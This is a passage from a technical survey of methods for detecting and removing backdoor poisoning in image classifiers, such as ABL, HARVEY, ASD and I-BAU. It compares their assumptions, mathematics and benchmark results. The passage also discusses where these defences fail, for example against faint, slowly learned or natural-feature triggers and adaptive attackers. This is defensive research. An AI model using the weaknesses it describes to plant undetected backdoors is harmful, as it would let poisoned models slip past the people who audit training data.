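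Some of the competing methods were probably tested under harder conditions than usual. Each method that needs clean data got 30 images per class, the number at which SCR's performance levels off. That is 300 images on CIFAR-10, whereas Li, Chen and colleagues used 2,500 images and a poison ratio of 10% in their own early experiments with PSBD. Many detectors do worse when triggers are rare or faint. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues lowered the poison ratio from 5% to 1% and halved the strength of a blended trigger, SCAn's average AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.685. But a shortage of clean images cannot explain every poor result, because confusion training had 3,000 on CIFAR-100 and still missed three attacks completely.

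The eight methods in the comparison do not include MSPC, Meta-Sift or ASSET, the closest to SCR in design, so it does not show how SCR ranks against them. Their published figures come from different poison ratios and versions of the attacks.

It is also unclear how well SCR handles two kinds of attacker. One knows about SCR and designs a trigger that moves the features of different images in different directions, or hardly moves them at all. Yang and colleagues report their test of an adaptive attacker in one of the missing appendices, so the result is not public. The other attacker uses several target labels. SCR's screening assumes only one, and Yang and colleagues leave the extension to future work. Hou, Luo and colleagues did test FLARE on attacks in which each class has a different target label, and on attacks with no fixed target.

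## Repeated splitting and the search for the strongest feature

MSPC, SCR and trigger reconstruction all learn a description of what the poisoned images have in common. Other methods instead train a network, use its losses to choose a subset of the data, train again on that subset, and repeat. They differ in whether they treat a low loss as a sign that a sample is clean or poisoned.

### Keeping the samples that fit best

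Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, take a low loss as a sign of a clean sample. They start from the trimmed loss, an idea from robust statistics. The defender chooses a fraction α of the n samples, together with model parameters θ, so that the total loss on the chosen samples is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \min_{S:\, |S| = \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor} \; \sum_{i \in S} L_i(\theta).$$

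Finding the exact minimum is hard even for linear regression, so Shen and Sanghavi alternate between training a model and selecting samples. Their algorithm, ITLM, trains a model on all the data, keeps the αn samples with the lowest losses, retrains on those, and then selects again from the full dataset. Both steps are meant to lower the same sum of losses, so neither problem is nested inside the other, and ITLM is not strictly bi-level. It needs no clean data, but the defender has to set α.

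For linear regression, they prove that the model approaches the true parameters θ\* quickly. If α is below the real share of clean samples, that share is high enough, and there is enough data, then with high probability each round satisfies

$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta^* \rVert \leq \kappa_t \lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert + c_1 \sqrt{\kappa_t}\, \sigma + \frac{c_2\, \xi_t}{n}\, \sigma, \qquad \kappa_t \leq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

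Here σ is the noise in the clean samples, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and ξₜ grows more slowly than n. Without noise, a model that starts at a distance of 8 from θ\* is within 4 after one round, 2 after two and 1 after three. With noise, the middle term remains no matter how much data the defender has, so the method gets close to θ\* without reaching it. The theorem allows arbitrary errors in the outputs but none in the inputs, so it does not cover backdoor attacks, which alter the inputs.

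The trimmed loss can also favour the bad samples. Suppose the model is a single number, the loss is the squared error, the clean values are 0, 3 and 6, and the bad values are 9 and 9. The best fit to the three clean values is 3, with a total loss of 18. The best fit to 6, 9 and 9 is 8, with a total loss of 6. A defender who keeps the three values with the lowest total loss would therefore keep both bad ones. Poisoned images that share a trigger and a label can form a similarly tight group.

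Large networks can eventually fit every sample. The loss is then close to zero on any subset, so the objective no longer distinguishes between subsets. Samples have to be selected by how early the network learns them instead, which is why Shen and Sanghavi stop training early in most rounds.

The ITLM experiments used CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the dataset, and small X-shaped or L-shaped marks as triggers. Early in training, the network was more accurate on the clean images than on the poisoned ones. With α at 0.98, ITLM discarded 1,000 images per round. Across the four reported attacks, the success rate fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The defence worked poorly without early stopping.

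### When the network learns the trigger first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found the opposite order. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, and every time the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. In that situation ITLM would discard 1,000 clean images and raise the poison ratio from 10% to 10.2%.

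The number of poisoned images probably matters more than the type of attack. Li and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned images instead of 250, and they found that the loss on BadNets images falls faster as the poison ratio rises from 1% to 10%. They note that the earlier experiments covered only simple BadNets attacks, but that can't be the whole explanation, because BadNets was among the attacks their own network learned quickly.

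Their method, ABL, uses low loss as a sign of poison. Simply taking the images with the lowest losses is unreliable, because after 20 epochs many clean images have low losses too. ABL therefore changes the training objective to

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sign}\left(L_i(\theta) - \gamma\right) L_i(\theta),$$

with γ normally at 0.5. Training lowers a sample's loss while it is above γ and raises it again once it falls below. This holds most clean losses near 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the given label. Poisoned samples fall so quickly that they get past the barrier.

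After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest losses. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, all 500 isolated images were poisoned, but when Li and colleagues left out the barrier, 26% were. ABL then trains on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, it raises the loss on the isolated images while lowering it on the rest, so the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target label. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98% to 8%.

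ABL finds a small, pure sample of the poisoned images and leaves the rest in the dataset. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 isolated images and retrained from scratch, BadNets still succeeded every time, because about 4,500 poisoned images remained. ABL can therefore succeed as a defence despite its middling AUROC in Pal and colleagues' comparison, which measured how well it ranked every image.

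How well ABL works also depends on the attack and the dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, reran ABL and chose the best of several values of γ for each test. The Blended attack still succeeded more than 97% of the time on Tiny ImageNet and in one of two tests on GTSRB.

### Growing a clean pool

A low loss on a sample suggests that it is poisoned if the network has learned the trigger, but clean if the network has learned only from clean images. Adaptively splitting dataset-based defence (ASD), which Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, uses both facts at different stages.

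ASD starts with ten clean images per class and divides the data into a clean pool and a polluted pool. The network learns from images and labels in the clean pool but only from images in the polluted pool, an approach known as semi-supervised learning. The wrong labels in the polluted pool therefore cannot teach it the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the pools change in three stages:

1. For the first 60 epochs, ASD gradually adds the lowest-loss samples of each class to the clean pool.
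2. Until epoch 90, it selects the lowest-loss samples from the whole dataset, regardless of class. This makes it less likely to take poisoned samples from the target class.
3. Until epoch 120, it also looks for hard clean samples, such as unusual photographs, whose losses are as high as those of poisoned samples.

For the last of these stages, ASD copies the network and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole suspect dataset with its labels. If θ are the original parameters and θ′ those of the copy, the drop in loss for sample i is

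$$d_i = L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta').$$

The temporary copy of the model learns the trigger quickly, so its loss on poisoned samples drops sharply. Its loss on hard clean samples drops less, so ASD adds the samples with the smallest drops to the clean pool, then discards the copy. Without this stage, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 80%.

With all three stages, accuracy averaged 93.3% over six attacks, compared with 94.2% for the undefended network, and the attack success rate averaged 1.1%. Five of the attacks poisoned 5% of the data, and the label-consistent attack poisoned 25% of the target class.

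Because the clean pool grows from the initial samples, mistakes in those samples can spread. With up to three poisoned images among the 100 initial samples, no attack tested succeeded more than about 4% of the time. With four, Blended succeeded 99.9% of the time and the label-consistent attack 98.9%, while BadNets and WaNet stayed below 6%. A defender without clean samples from the same source as the training data may still be able to use ASD. When Gao and colleagues replaced the initial samples with 100 ImageNet images, the success rates of four attacks stayed below 4%.

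### HARVEY: a model that specialises in the poison

Zhao and Wressnegger argue that learning a backdoor is easier than learning to recognise ordinary objects, so a defender should train a network on the poison and use it to find the rest. Their method, HARVEY, needs no clean data. It measures how well a sample fits with the reverse cross-entropy,

$$L_{\text{RCE}} = C\left(1 - p(y \mid x)\right),$$

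where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to the sample's label and C is a constant. The steps are:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs, and take the half of the samples with the lowest losses as suspects.
2. Start a new network and train it for ten epochs on the suspects, with an ABL-style barrier at 0.01. Then train it for one epoch to raise the loss on the presumed clean samples that it classifies correctly.
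3. Flag every sample in the dataset whose loss is below C/2. The half of the flagged samples with the lowest losses become the new suspects, plus a few others if a class has almost disappeared.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same network, for 20 rounds in total.
5. Use the network from the first round to check the final list, and release the samples on which its loss is high.
6. Train the final model on everything not flagged.

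The check in step 5 addresses the missing-class problem that seems to affect MSPC. By the last round, the network is so biased towards the backdoor that it also fits most clean images of the target class, but the first-round network still distinguishes those images from the poisoned ones.

Zhao and Wressnegger consider the reverse cross-entropy essential, but it ranks samples in the same order as ordinary cross-entropy, since both fall as p(y|x) rises. The results differ because of the cut-off. With the reverse cross-entropy, the cut-off is C/2, which flags samples whose label has a probability above one half, whatever the value of C. When they switched to cross-entropy, they set the cut-off at 5, which flags every sample whose label has a probability above 0.7%. Accuracy then fell to between 84% and 90% because too few clean images remained. A cut-off of 0.69 would have given the same split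 as the reverse cross-entropy.

The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The poison ratio was 10%, except for the label-consistent attack, which altered half of the target class. The IAB attack generates a different trigger for each image. The numbers of clean images flagged are calculated from the reported TPR and precision.

| Attack | TPR | Precision | Clean images flagged | Attack success rate after training | Accuracy, undefended → HARVEY |
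|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 56% | 3,980 | 0.6% | 93.8% → 93.3% |
| Trojan | 99.8% | 75% | 1,700 | 0.9% | 93.6% → 94.0% |
| Blended | 100% | 70% | 2,160 | 0.6% | 94.0% → 93.4% |
| Label-consistent | 99.9% | 61% | 1,620 | 0.5% | 94.3% → 93.5% |
| IAB | 100% | 68% | 2,390 | 0.8% | 93.6% → 93.1% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 67% | 2,390 | 1.2% | 93.4% → 93.6% |

HARVEY flags 3% to 9% of clean images, somewhat fewer than MSPC flagged on CIFAR-10. More importantly, accuracy hardly changes, so the final model has probably not lost most of a class. On Tiny ImageNet, TPR averaged 99.7% and precision 91%. The whole procedure took 57 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 31 minutes for ordinary training.

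An unpoisoned dataset also contains easy samples, so HARVEY will still search for a group to specialise in. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, by 0.1 points with ResNet-18 and 0.9 points with a smaller network.

Zhao and Wressnegger also simulated an attacker who knows the method and fills part of the dataset with copies of one aeroplane picture. The copies are very easy to learn, so the network might learn them instead of the trigger. HARVEY flagged more clean images, and accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, but no attack succeeded more than 2.6% of the time. The triggers were as easy to learn as before, so the test does not cover an attacker who makes the network learn the trigger slowly.

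### A trigger as an ordinary feature

All these methods assume something about how poisoned data differ from natural data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every detector must make such an assumption, because a trigger can be a feature that occurs naturally.

Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The network trained on this data tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat. Someone could have collected similar pictures honestly by photographing cats in hats. If an honest collector and an attacker can produce the same dataset, a detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

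A dataset can contain features that work as backdoor triggers even though no attacker planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can be enough to make a network trained on the original ImageNet classify the picture as a tennis ball. Earlier researchers found that deer antlers have the same effect for the deer class in CIFAR-10. An attacker could use either feature without poisoning the training data.

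Khaddaj and colleagues' argument rests on examples, not a formal theorem, but it seems right for a defender who has only the data. Extra information can help. For example, if hats are common on the cats in a suspect dataset but absent from a large trusted collection, the defender has a reason to investigate.

Existing detectors assume, for instance, that poisoned samples form a separate group inside the network or that the trigger is small. An attacker can violate either assumption and still have a working backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues wanted an assumption that an attacker could not violate without weakening the attack, so they assume the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

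### Measuring the strength of a feature

They define a feature as any property φ that an image either has or lacks, such as containing a patch or showing cat ears. Its support Φ is the set of training samples that have it. To measure how much these samples help one another, let f(z) be the margin on sample z, which is the raw score for its label minus the highest score for any other class. Let g(k) be the average margin on samples with the feature when the network trains on exactly k other samples that have it. The strength at k is

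$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

If the margin on patched images averages −2.0 after training on 100 other patched images and −1.9 after training on 101, the patch's strength at 100 samples is 0.1. The method assumes that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with the same number of samples.

Measuring this directly would require a separate experiment for every possible feature. Khaddaj and colleagues instead use datamodels, an earlier technique that predicts the result of training from the list of samples used. They train 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and record the margins on each sample. They then fit a linear approximation,

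$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(z; S')\right] \approx \sum_{j \in S'} w_{zj},$$

where S′ is the training subset and the weight w_zj estimates how much including sample j raises the margin on sample z. With these weights, the strength of any feature with p samples out of n is approximately

$$s_\phi \approx \frac{1}{p} \sum_{z \in \Phi} \left[ \frac{1}{p} \sum_{j \in \Phi} w_{zj} - \frac{1}{n-p} \sum_{j \notin \Phi} w_{zj} \right].$$

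The subtraction is there because all the subsets have the same size, so adding a sample with the feature means leaving out one without it.

Finding the poisoned samples now means choosing the p samples that maximise this expression. Suppose there are four images, and images 1 and 2 are poisoned. The weights are 0.6 between images 1 and 2, 0.2 between images 3 and 4, 0.1 between all other pairs, and zero for an image on itself. The strength is then 0.2 for images 1 and 2, 0 for images 3 and 4, and −0.2 for a mixed pair such as 1 and 3. The poisoned pair has the highest strength because its members help each other more than the remaining images help them.

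Datamodels remove the inner problem because their weights predict the outcome of any training run. This leaves a single selection problem, with no trigger or network to fit. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned set is its unique solution if the trigger is stronger than the other features by a large enough margin compared with the datamodels' error. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so a defender cannot check whether a particular dataset satisfies it.

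### An approximate search

The selection problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. The defender also doesn't know p, so Khaddaj and colleagues try several sizes k. For each size, they start from k random samples and repeatedly swap one chosen sample for one outside the set, always making the swap that raises the objective most. When no swap helps, they start again from another random set, 1,000 times for each size.

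A single run may stop at a poor solution, so they combine all the runs. Each sample gets the score

$$s_i = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{l=1}^{1000} v_i^{(k,l)},$$

where v is 1 if run l for size k ended with sample i in the set. Smaller sets count for more. The defender deletes the samples with the highest scores, normally 10% of the dataset, so the method still needs a hand-set cut-off.

The next table gives the results of eight tests on CIFAR-10. The "premise" column gives the AUROC when the researchers compute each sample's strength from the true list of poisoned images, which a defender does not have. The "search" column gives the AUROC of scores that a defender could compute. The last column gives the share of triggered test images that the network classifies correctly, before and after the defence.

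| Test | Attack | Poison ratio | Premise | Search | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.943 | 20% → 85% |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 0.609 | 0.923 | 13% → 83% |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 0.980 | 0.744 | 50% → 84% |
| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 0.977 | 0.802 | 11% → 84% |
| 5 | Label-consistent | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.934 | 76% → 84% |
| 6 | Label-consistent | 5% | 0.999 | 0.932 | 42% → 85% |
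| 7 | Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 0.970 | 0.911 | 72% → 84% |
| 8 | Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 0.983 | 0.955 | 52% → 85% |

The assumption holds well in tests 3 and 4, but the search recovers much less than the true list would allow. Better optimisation could improve the method without changing this assumption. Deletion worked in all eight tests and lowered accuracy on clean images by between 1.6 and 3.3 points.

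ISPL, an older method that assumes poisoned samples do not help the network classify clean ones, did slightly better than the strongest-feature method on triggered images in the first six tests. In test 8, however, ISPL reached only 71%, compared with 85% for the strongest-feature method. Training time is a serious obstacle to using the strongest-feature method. If each of the 100,000 networks took one minute to train, training them all would take 69 days on one processor.

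### Triggers that are neither easy nor strong

Li and colleagues argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn, because otherwise the attack would fail or need far more poisoned images. Shen and Sanghavi's experiment is a counterexample to the stronger claim that networks learn poison before clean data. Early in training, their network did worse on the 250 poisoned images, yet the finished backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time, so a trigger only has to be learned by the end of training. HARVEY may still work against such an attack because it trains for 20 epochs before its first split, but the poison is not guaranteed to be in the low-loss half.

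However, ABL can still stop some attacks that are weak or that the network learns slowly. The network learned three of the nine attacks more slowly, including SIG, a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes. ABL cut the success rate of each to below 0.1%. When Li and colleagues lowered the poison ratio to 1%, SIG succeeded 62% of the time and the label-consistent attack 54%. ABL cut both rates to at most 0.01%.

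ABL's worst result on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison was against the composite attack, which combines natural features to make its trigger and still succeeded 30% of the time. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' view that triggers made of ordinary features are the hardest to separate. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Blended, which succeeded 16% of the time. They suggest that its pattern mixes with the background and resembles natural artefacts. They say the same of SIG, but ABL defended very well against SIG on CIFAR-10, so the explanation is incomplete.

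The assumption about strength can fail when an attack has more poisoned images than it needs. In test 2, half of the 2,500 poisoned images were enough for a fully working backdoor, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was almost zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%, which raised the premise AUROC to 0.993. The search result for test 2 in the table uses these smaller subsets. However, they found the cause by looking at the poisoned images, which a defender could not identify in advance. A defender would have to try several subset sizes and train a new collection of networks for each.

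They argue that a backdoor must raise the margin on triggered images from low to high as the number of poisoned samples grows, so the strength must be large somewhere along the way. But it may not be large at the point where they measure it. The average strength is the total increase in margin divided by the number of poisoned images. If the margin rises by 10, that is 0.4 per image for an attack with 25 images and 0.002 for one with 5,000. The strength assumption should therefore suit rare, efficient triggers better than common ones, whereas the assumption about fast learning works better when there are many poisoned images.

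Clean-label attacks complicate this because the definition of strength uses triggered training images, which a network may classify correctly without having seen the trigger before. The margin can then start high and have little room to rise. The distortion in the label-consistent attack prevents this, which may be why its trigger is so strong in tests 5 and 6. The assumption still held in tests 7 and 8, which leave the images undistorted. Narcissus would be a harder case because its trigger resembles the target class, but neither Khaddaj and colleagues nor Zhao and Wressnegger tested it.

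Khaddaj and colleagues also argue more generally that if some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defender has no reason to flag the weaker one first. This is reasonable if the aim is to find whatever an attacker could exploit. It is less reassuring for a defender who wants to remove a particular attack, because samples with the stronger natural feature could make up the 10% that the defender deletes, leaving the attacker with a working trigger.

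## How the solvers compare

No defender can compute the inner solution for every possible choice of suspects, so practical methods replace it with something cheaper. The yes-or-no indicators themselves cause no trouble as long as the inner variable μ stays fixed. The outer objective is then

$$\sum_i (1 - w_i)\, L(x_i, \mu) = \sum_i L(x_i, \mu) - \sum_i w_i\, L(x_i, \mu),$$

which is linear in w. A straight line over the range from 0 to 1 is lowest at one end, so MSPC's rule of flagging every sample with a positive loss remains the best choice even if wᵢ may take fractional values. Relaxing w loses nothing, and there is nothing to round afterwards.

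The problem is hard because changing w also changes the inner solution, and with it every loss in the sum. Relaxing w to allow fractional weights can therefore change the answer. Suppose three samples score 2, 1 and −1 under mask A, and 0.5, 2 and −10 under mask B. The best yes-or-no split flags only sample 2, which makes B the inner solution and gives an outer value of −9.5. Raising the weight of sample 1 to just under two thirds keeps B as the inner solution and lowers the outer value to about −9.8. Once the weight passes two thirds, the inner solution becomes A and the outer value jumps to about −0.3.

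### Why the starting point matters

Alternation can get stuck, as in the earlier four-image example, and a case with five samples shows how much depends on where it starts. The last two samples are poisoned, and there are again only two masks:

| | Sample 1 (clean) | Sample 2 (clean) | Sample 3 (clean) | Sample 4 (poisoned) | Sample 5 (poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under A | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
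| Score under B | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1 | 1 |

A defender who starts from mask A flags samples 1 and 2, the ones with positive scores. Their scores total 1.2 under A and −1.8 under B, so the inner problem keeps A and the alternation stops. The outer value is −0.6, and both flagged samples are clean. A defender who starts from mask B flags samples 4 and 5, whose scores total 2 under B and −0.4 under A. The alternation then stops at an outer value of −2.7, the lowest possible, with the clean and poisoned samples correctly separated.

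Starting with every sample flagged also leads to A, by a total of 0.6 to −0.7. Of the 31 possible starting lists with at least one suspect, 21 lead to A and 10 to B. A defender could start from several random lists and keep the result with the lowest outer value. Five tries would have an 86% chance of reaching B at least once.

Random restarts would help much less on a real dataset. If 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, a random half of it almost always contains between 9.5% and 10.5% poison, so the inner problem would get nearly the same input every time. Starting once from each class would make more sense, because one of those starts would be the target class, half of which is poisoned in the earlier example. MSPC starts only once, from a mask that keeps every pixel.

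A more accurate gradient would not solve this problem. Suppose the defender moves gradually from the wrong split to the right one, lowering the weights of samples 1 and 2 from 1 to 0 while raising those of samples 4 and 5 from 0 to 1. The outer value climbs from −0.6 to 0.29 until just over halfway, when the inner solution switches to B and the value drops to −1.01. It then falls steadily to −2.7. Before the switch, small changes in w don't affect the inner solution, so even the exact gradient points back to the wrong split.

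### Deriving the hypergradient

When the inner solution does change smoothly, the defender can calculate its effect by implicit differentiation. Let x be the outer variable and y\*(x) the minimum of the inner objective G. The gradient of G with respect to y is zero at this minimum:

$$\nabla_y G(x, y^*(x)) = 0.$$

This holds for every x, so the derivative of the left side with respect to x must also be zero:

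$$\nabla^2_{yx} G + \nabla^2_{yy} G\, \frac{dy^*}{dx} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dy^*}{dx} = -\left[\nabla^2_{yy} G\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{yx} G.$$

Putting this into the chain rule for the outer objective F gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{d}{dx} F(x, y^*(x)) = \nabla_x F - \nabla^2_{xy} G \left[\nabla^2_{yy} G\right]^{-1} \nabla_y F.$$

In the earlier example with F = (x − 2)² + y² and G = (y − x)², the second derivatives of G are 2 and −2, so y\* changes at the same rate as x. The hypergradient is 2(x − 2) + 2x, which is zero at the true solution, x = 1. Without the second term, 2x, it would be zero at x = 2, where the alternating method stopped.

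The hardest part to compute is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian has a row and a column for every inner variable. A mask for a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values, so its Hessian has about a million entries, which a computer can handle easily. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian would take up about 480 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

A solver does not have to store or invert this matrix, however. For the sample-selection problem, write H for the sum of the suspects' second-derivative matrices, each weighted by wⱼ. The hypergradient is then

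$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i} = -L_i - v \cdot \nabla_\mu L_i, \qquad \text{where} \qquad H v = \sum_j (1 - w_j)\, \nabla_\mu L_j.$$

The vector v is the same for every sample, so solving one system of equations is enough for all 50,000 indicators. The conjugate gradient method solves such systems step by step, using only products of H with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients.

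The main obstacles for MSPC, more than computing power, are that its outer score is a step function and that many mask values may be at their limits of 0 or 1. The inner gradient need not be zero at a limit, so the derivation does not apply to those values.

### Cheaper substitutes

MSPC leaves out the inverse-matrix term, which amounts to treating the inverse as zero. Meta-Sift replaces the inverse with the learning rate α, because its trial step moves the classifier by α times the gradient.

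This is accurate only in directions where the inner loss curves steeply. If the curvature in some direction is h, the exact factor is 1/h, while t gradient steps from the same point give

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha h)^t}{h}.$$

With α = 0.1 and h = 10, one step gives 0.1, which is exact. With h = 0.1, the exact factor is 10, but one step still gives 0.1, and a hundred steps would give 6.3. Meta-Sift therefore greatly underestimates effects that take many steps to develop, probably including those of slowly learned triggers. However, taking only one step keeps the search fast, and Meta-Sift only needs a good ranking of the samples, not exact weights.

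ASSET has no inner solution to differentiate, since both of its alternating steps change the same network. A simple case suggests one possible reason why Pan and colleagues found these steps more stable than lowering one loss and raising the other in a single joint step. Suppose both losses are hθ²/2 for a single parameter θ. The two gradients cancel exactly in a joint step, so θ does not move. Alternating steps multiply θ by

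$$(1 - \alpha h)(1 + \alpha h) = 1 - \alpha^2 h^2,$$

which pulls it slightly towards zero in each round. With αh = 0.1, the pull is 1% per round. Real networks are far more complicated, so this is only a partial explanation at best.

The choice of loss may also help. Pan and colleagues use the variance of the class scores on the clean images even when labels are available, because a small batch may contain few classes or an uneven mix of them. They found that this loss falls more steadily than cross-entropy.

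SCR replaces the yes-or-no indicators with membership probabilities, but these may be less soft than they sound. The mixture model in *SCR* fixes the variance σ² at 1. If the groups start out equally likely, the log-odds that an image with residual r belongs to the shifted group are then

$$u \cdot r - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert u \rVert^2.$$

If the shift u has length 1, an image with a residual of zero has a 38% chance of membership. If u has length 6, the chance is about one in 66 million, and the method effectively makes yes-or-no choices. Multiplying all the features by 6 would turn the first case into the second. Soft membership may therefore give little protection against a bad start when the features have a large scale.

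### Hypergradients in model repair

The clearest use of implicit hypergradients against backdoors is in repairing models. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, developed I-BAU, which starts from a backdoored model and a set of clean, labelled images. It solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq C} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\left(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\right).$$

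The inner problem is to find the one pattern δ that causes the most errors when added to every clean image, and the outer problem is to train the model θ to resist it. For CIFAR-10 images, δ has only 3,072 values, so the inverse matrix is far smaller than in Meta-Sift, where the inner variable is the network.

However, the argument for using the hypergradient in I-BAU has a gap. Both levels share one objective, so its gradient with respect to δ is zero when δ is an exact maximum inside the norm limit. The indirect part of the hypergradient is then zero too. The indirect part can matter only when the search for δ stops early or reaches the limit, but the inverse-matrix formula assumes that the gradient with respect to δ is zero. Zeng, Chen and colleagues apply the formula to unfinished patterns anyway, reasoning that second-order methods usually tolerate rough estimates of curvature. In MSPC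 and Meta-Sift, the two levels have different objectives, so the indirect part generally remains even when the inner solution is exact.

I-BAU nevertheless worked well. On CIFAR-10, with a 20% poisoning rate and 5,000 clean images, it cut the success rates of seven attacks from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on average. In another test, with only 100 clean images, one attack's success rate fell from almost 100% to 4%, but accuracy fell from 85% to 77%. I-BAU took about seven seconds to bring a typical attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 20%, compared with 45 seconds for the fastest other repair method.

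Zeng, Chen and colleagues also compared I-BAU with a method that simply alternates between finding a pattern and training against it. Over 20 runs, the alternating method reduced the attack success rate slowly and erratically, while I-BAU could stop the attack in one outer step. But the alternating method built its pattern by adding up perturbations found for individual images, which can cancel each other out, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the hypergradient.

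A more recent repair method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), prunes a network's channels instead of retraining its weights. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, give each channel two values between 0 and 1, a and s, and compute a mask and its inverse from them:

$$a' = \sigma\left(k(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\right) + s\,\sigma\left(k(\tfrac{1}{2} - a)\right), \qquad \bar{a}' = \sigma\left(k(\tfrac{1}{2} - a)\right) + s\,\sigma\left(k(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\right).$$

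Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and k sets how sharply it rises. When k is large and s is 0, one mask keeps the channel and the other removes it. When s is 1, both masks keep it, so channels that serve both ordinary recognition and the backdoor can stay in the network.

IMS first fits the masks to clean images, so that the main mask preserves the network's predictions and the inverse mask destroys them. The inner problem then finds a perturbation for each clean image that changes the full network's prediction and produces the same changed prediction under the inverse mask. The inverse mask removes the channels needed for ordinary recognition, so the perturbation has to act through the others, including any that carry the backdoor. Like MSPC, IMS holds the inner solution fixed during the outer step, which adjusts the masks so that the perturbations do not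 change the pruned network's predictions.

Dunnett and colleagues tested IMS with eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poison ratios. With two clean images per class, IMS had a median attack success rate of 5.6%, compared with 30% to 79% for six other pruning methods, but its median relative loss of accuracy was 17%. With 100 images per class, the medians for IMS fell to 4.2% and 6.5%, but FT-SAM, which retrains the weights, did better on both, at 3.3% and 0.0%.

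The results also show that the inner solution matters. The attack success rate after repair was lower when more of the perturbations pushed images into the attacker's target class. A defender could not use this as a check, because the check requires knowing the target class.

### The methods side by side

ASSET and SCR are not bi-level in the strict sense, so the first two columns for them list the two sets of unknowns.

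| Method | Inner variable | Outer variable | Relaxation | Clean data | Threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSPC | One mask for all images | Yes-or-no indicator per sample | Mask values from 0 to 1 | None | Score above 0 | List of suspected poison |
| Meta-Sift | Classifier | Network that assigns weights | Sample weights from 0 to 1 | None | Number of samples requested | Small clean subset |
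| ASSET | Small network that marks suspects | Detector network | None; no indicators to optimise | Usually 1,000 images, labels optional | Bell curve fitted to the lower half of the losses | List of suspected poison |
| SCR | Shift and poisoned share for each class | Membership of each sample | Membership from 0 to 1 | 30 labelled images per class | Computed from clean references | List of suspected poison |
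| I-BAU | One trigger pattern | Model parameters | None; no samples to select | 100 to 5,000 labelled images in tests | None | Repaired model |
| IMS | One perturbation per clean image | Pruning mask and selection values | Keep-or-prune choices from 0 to 1 | 2 to 100 labelled images per class in tests | None | Pruned model |

I-BAU and IMS avoid the selection problem because they never decide which training samples are poisoned.

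The automatic thresholds still depend on preset constants. SCR inspects a class if its shift exceeds the median shift across classes by more than ten times the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the classes differ. Within such a class, the cut-off for m clean references with mean score s̄ and standard deviation σ̂ is

$$\bar{s} + t_{0.99,\, m-1}\; \hat{\sigma} \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m}},$$

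where t is the 99% point of Student's t-distribution. With 30 references, the cut-off is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With three, it is 8, because such a small sample says little about the usual spread. This helps explain why SCR finds less poison when it has few references.

### Which convergence guarantees apply

Most theory of bi-level optimisation assumes that the inner objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The inner problem then has exactly one solution, the second-derivative matrix has an inverse, and the hypergradient exists. I-BAU's main convergence theorem, under which the error in the hypergradient shrinks as the number of inner steps grows, also relies on this assumption (or presumably on strong concavity, since I-BAU's inner problem is a maximisation). Neural networks do not satisfy the assumption,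 so the theorem does not cover the networks in the experiments.

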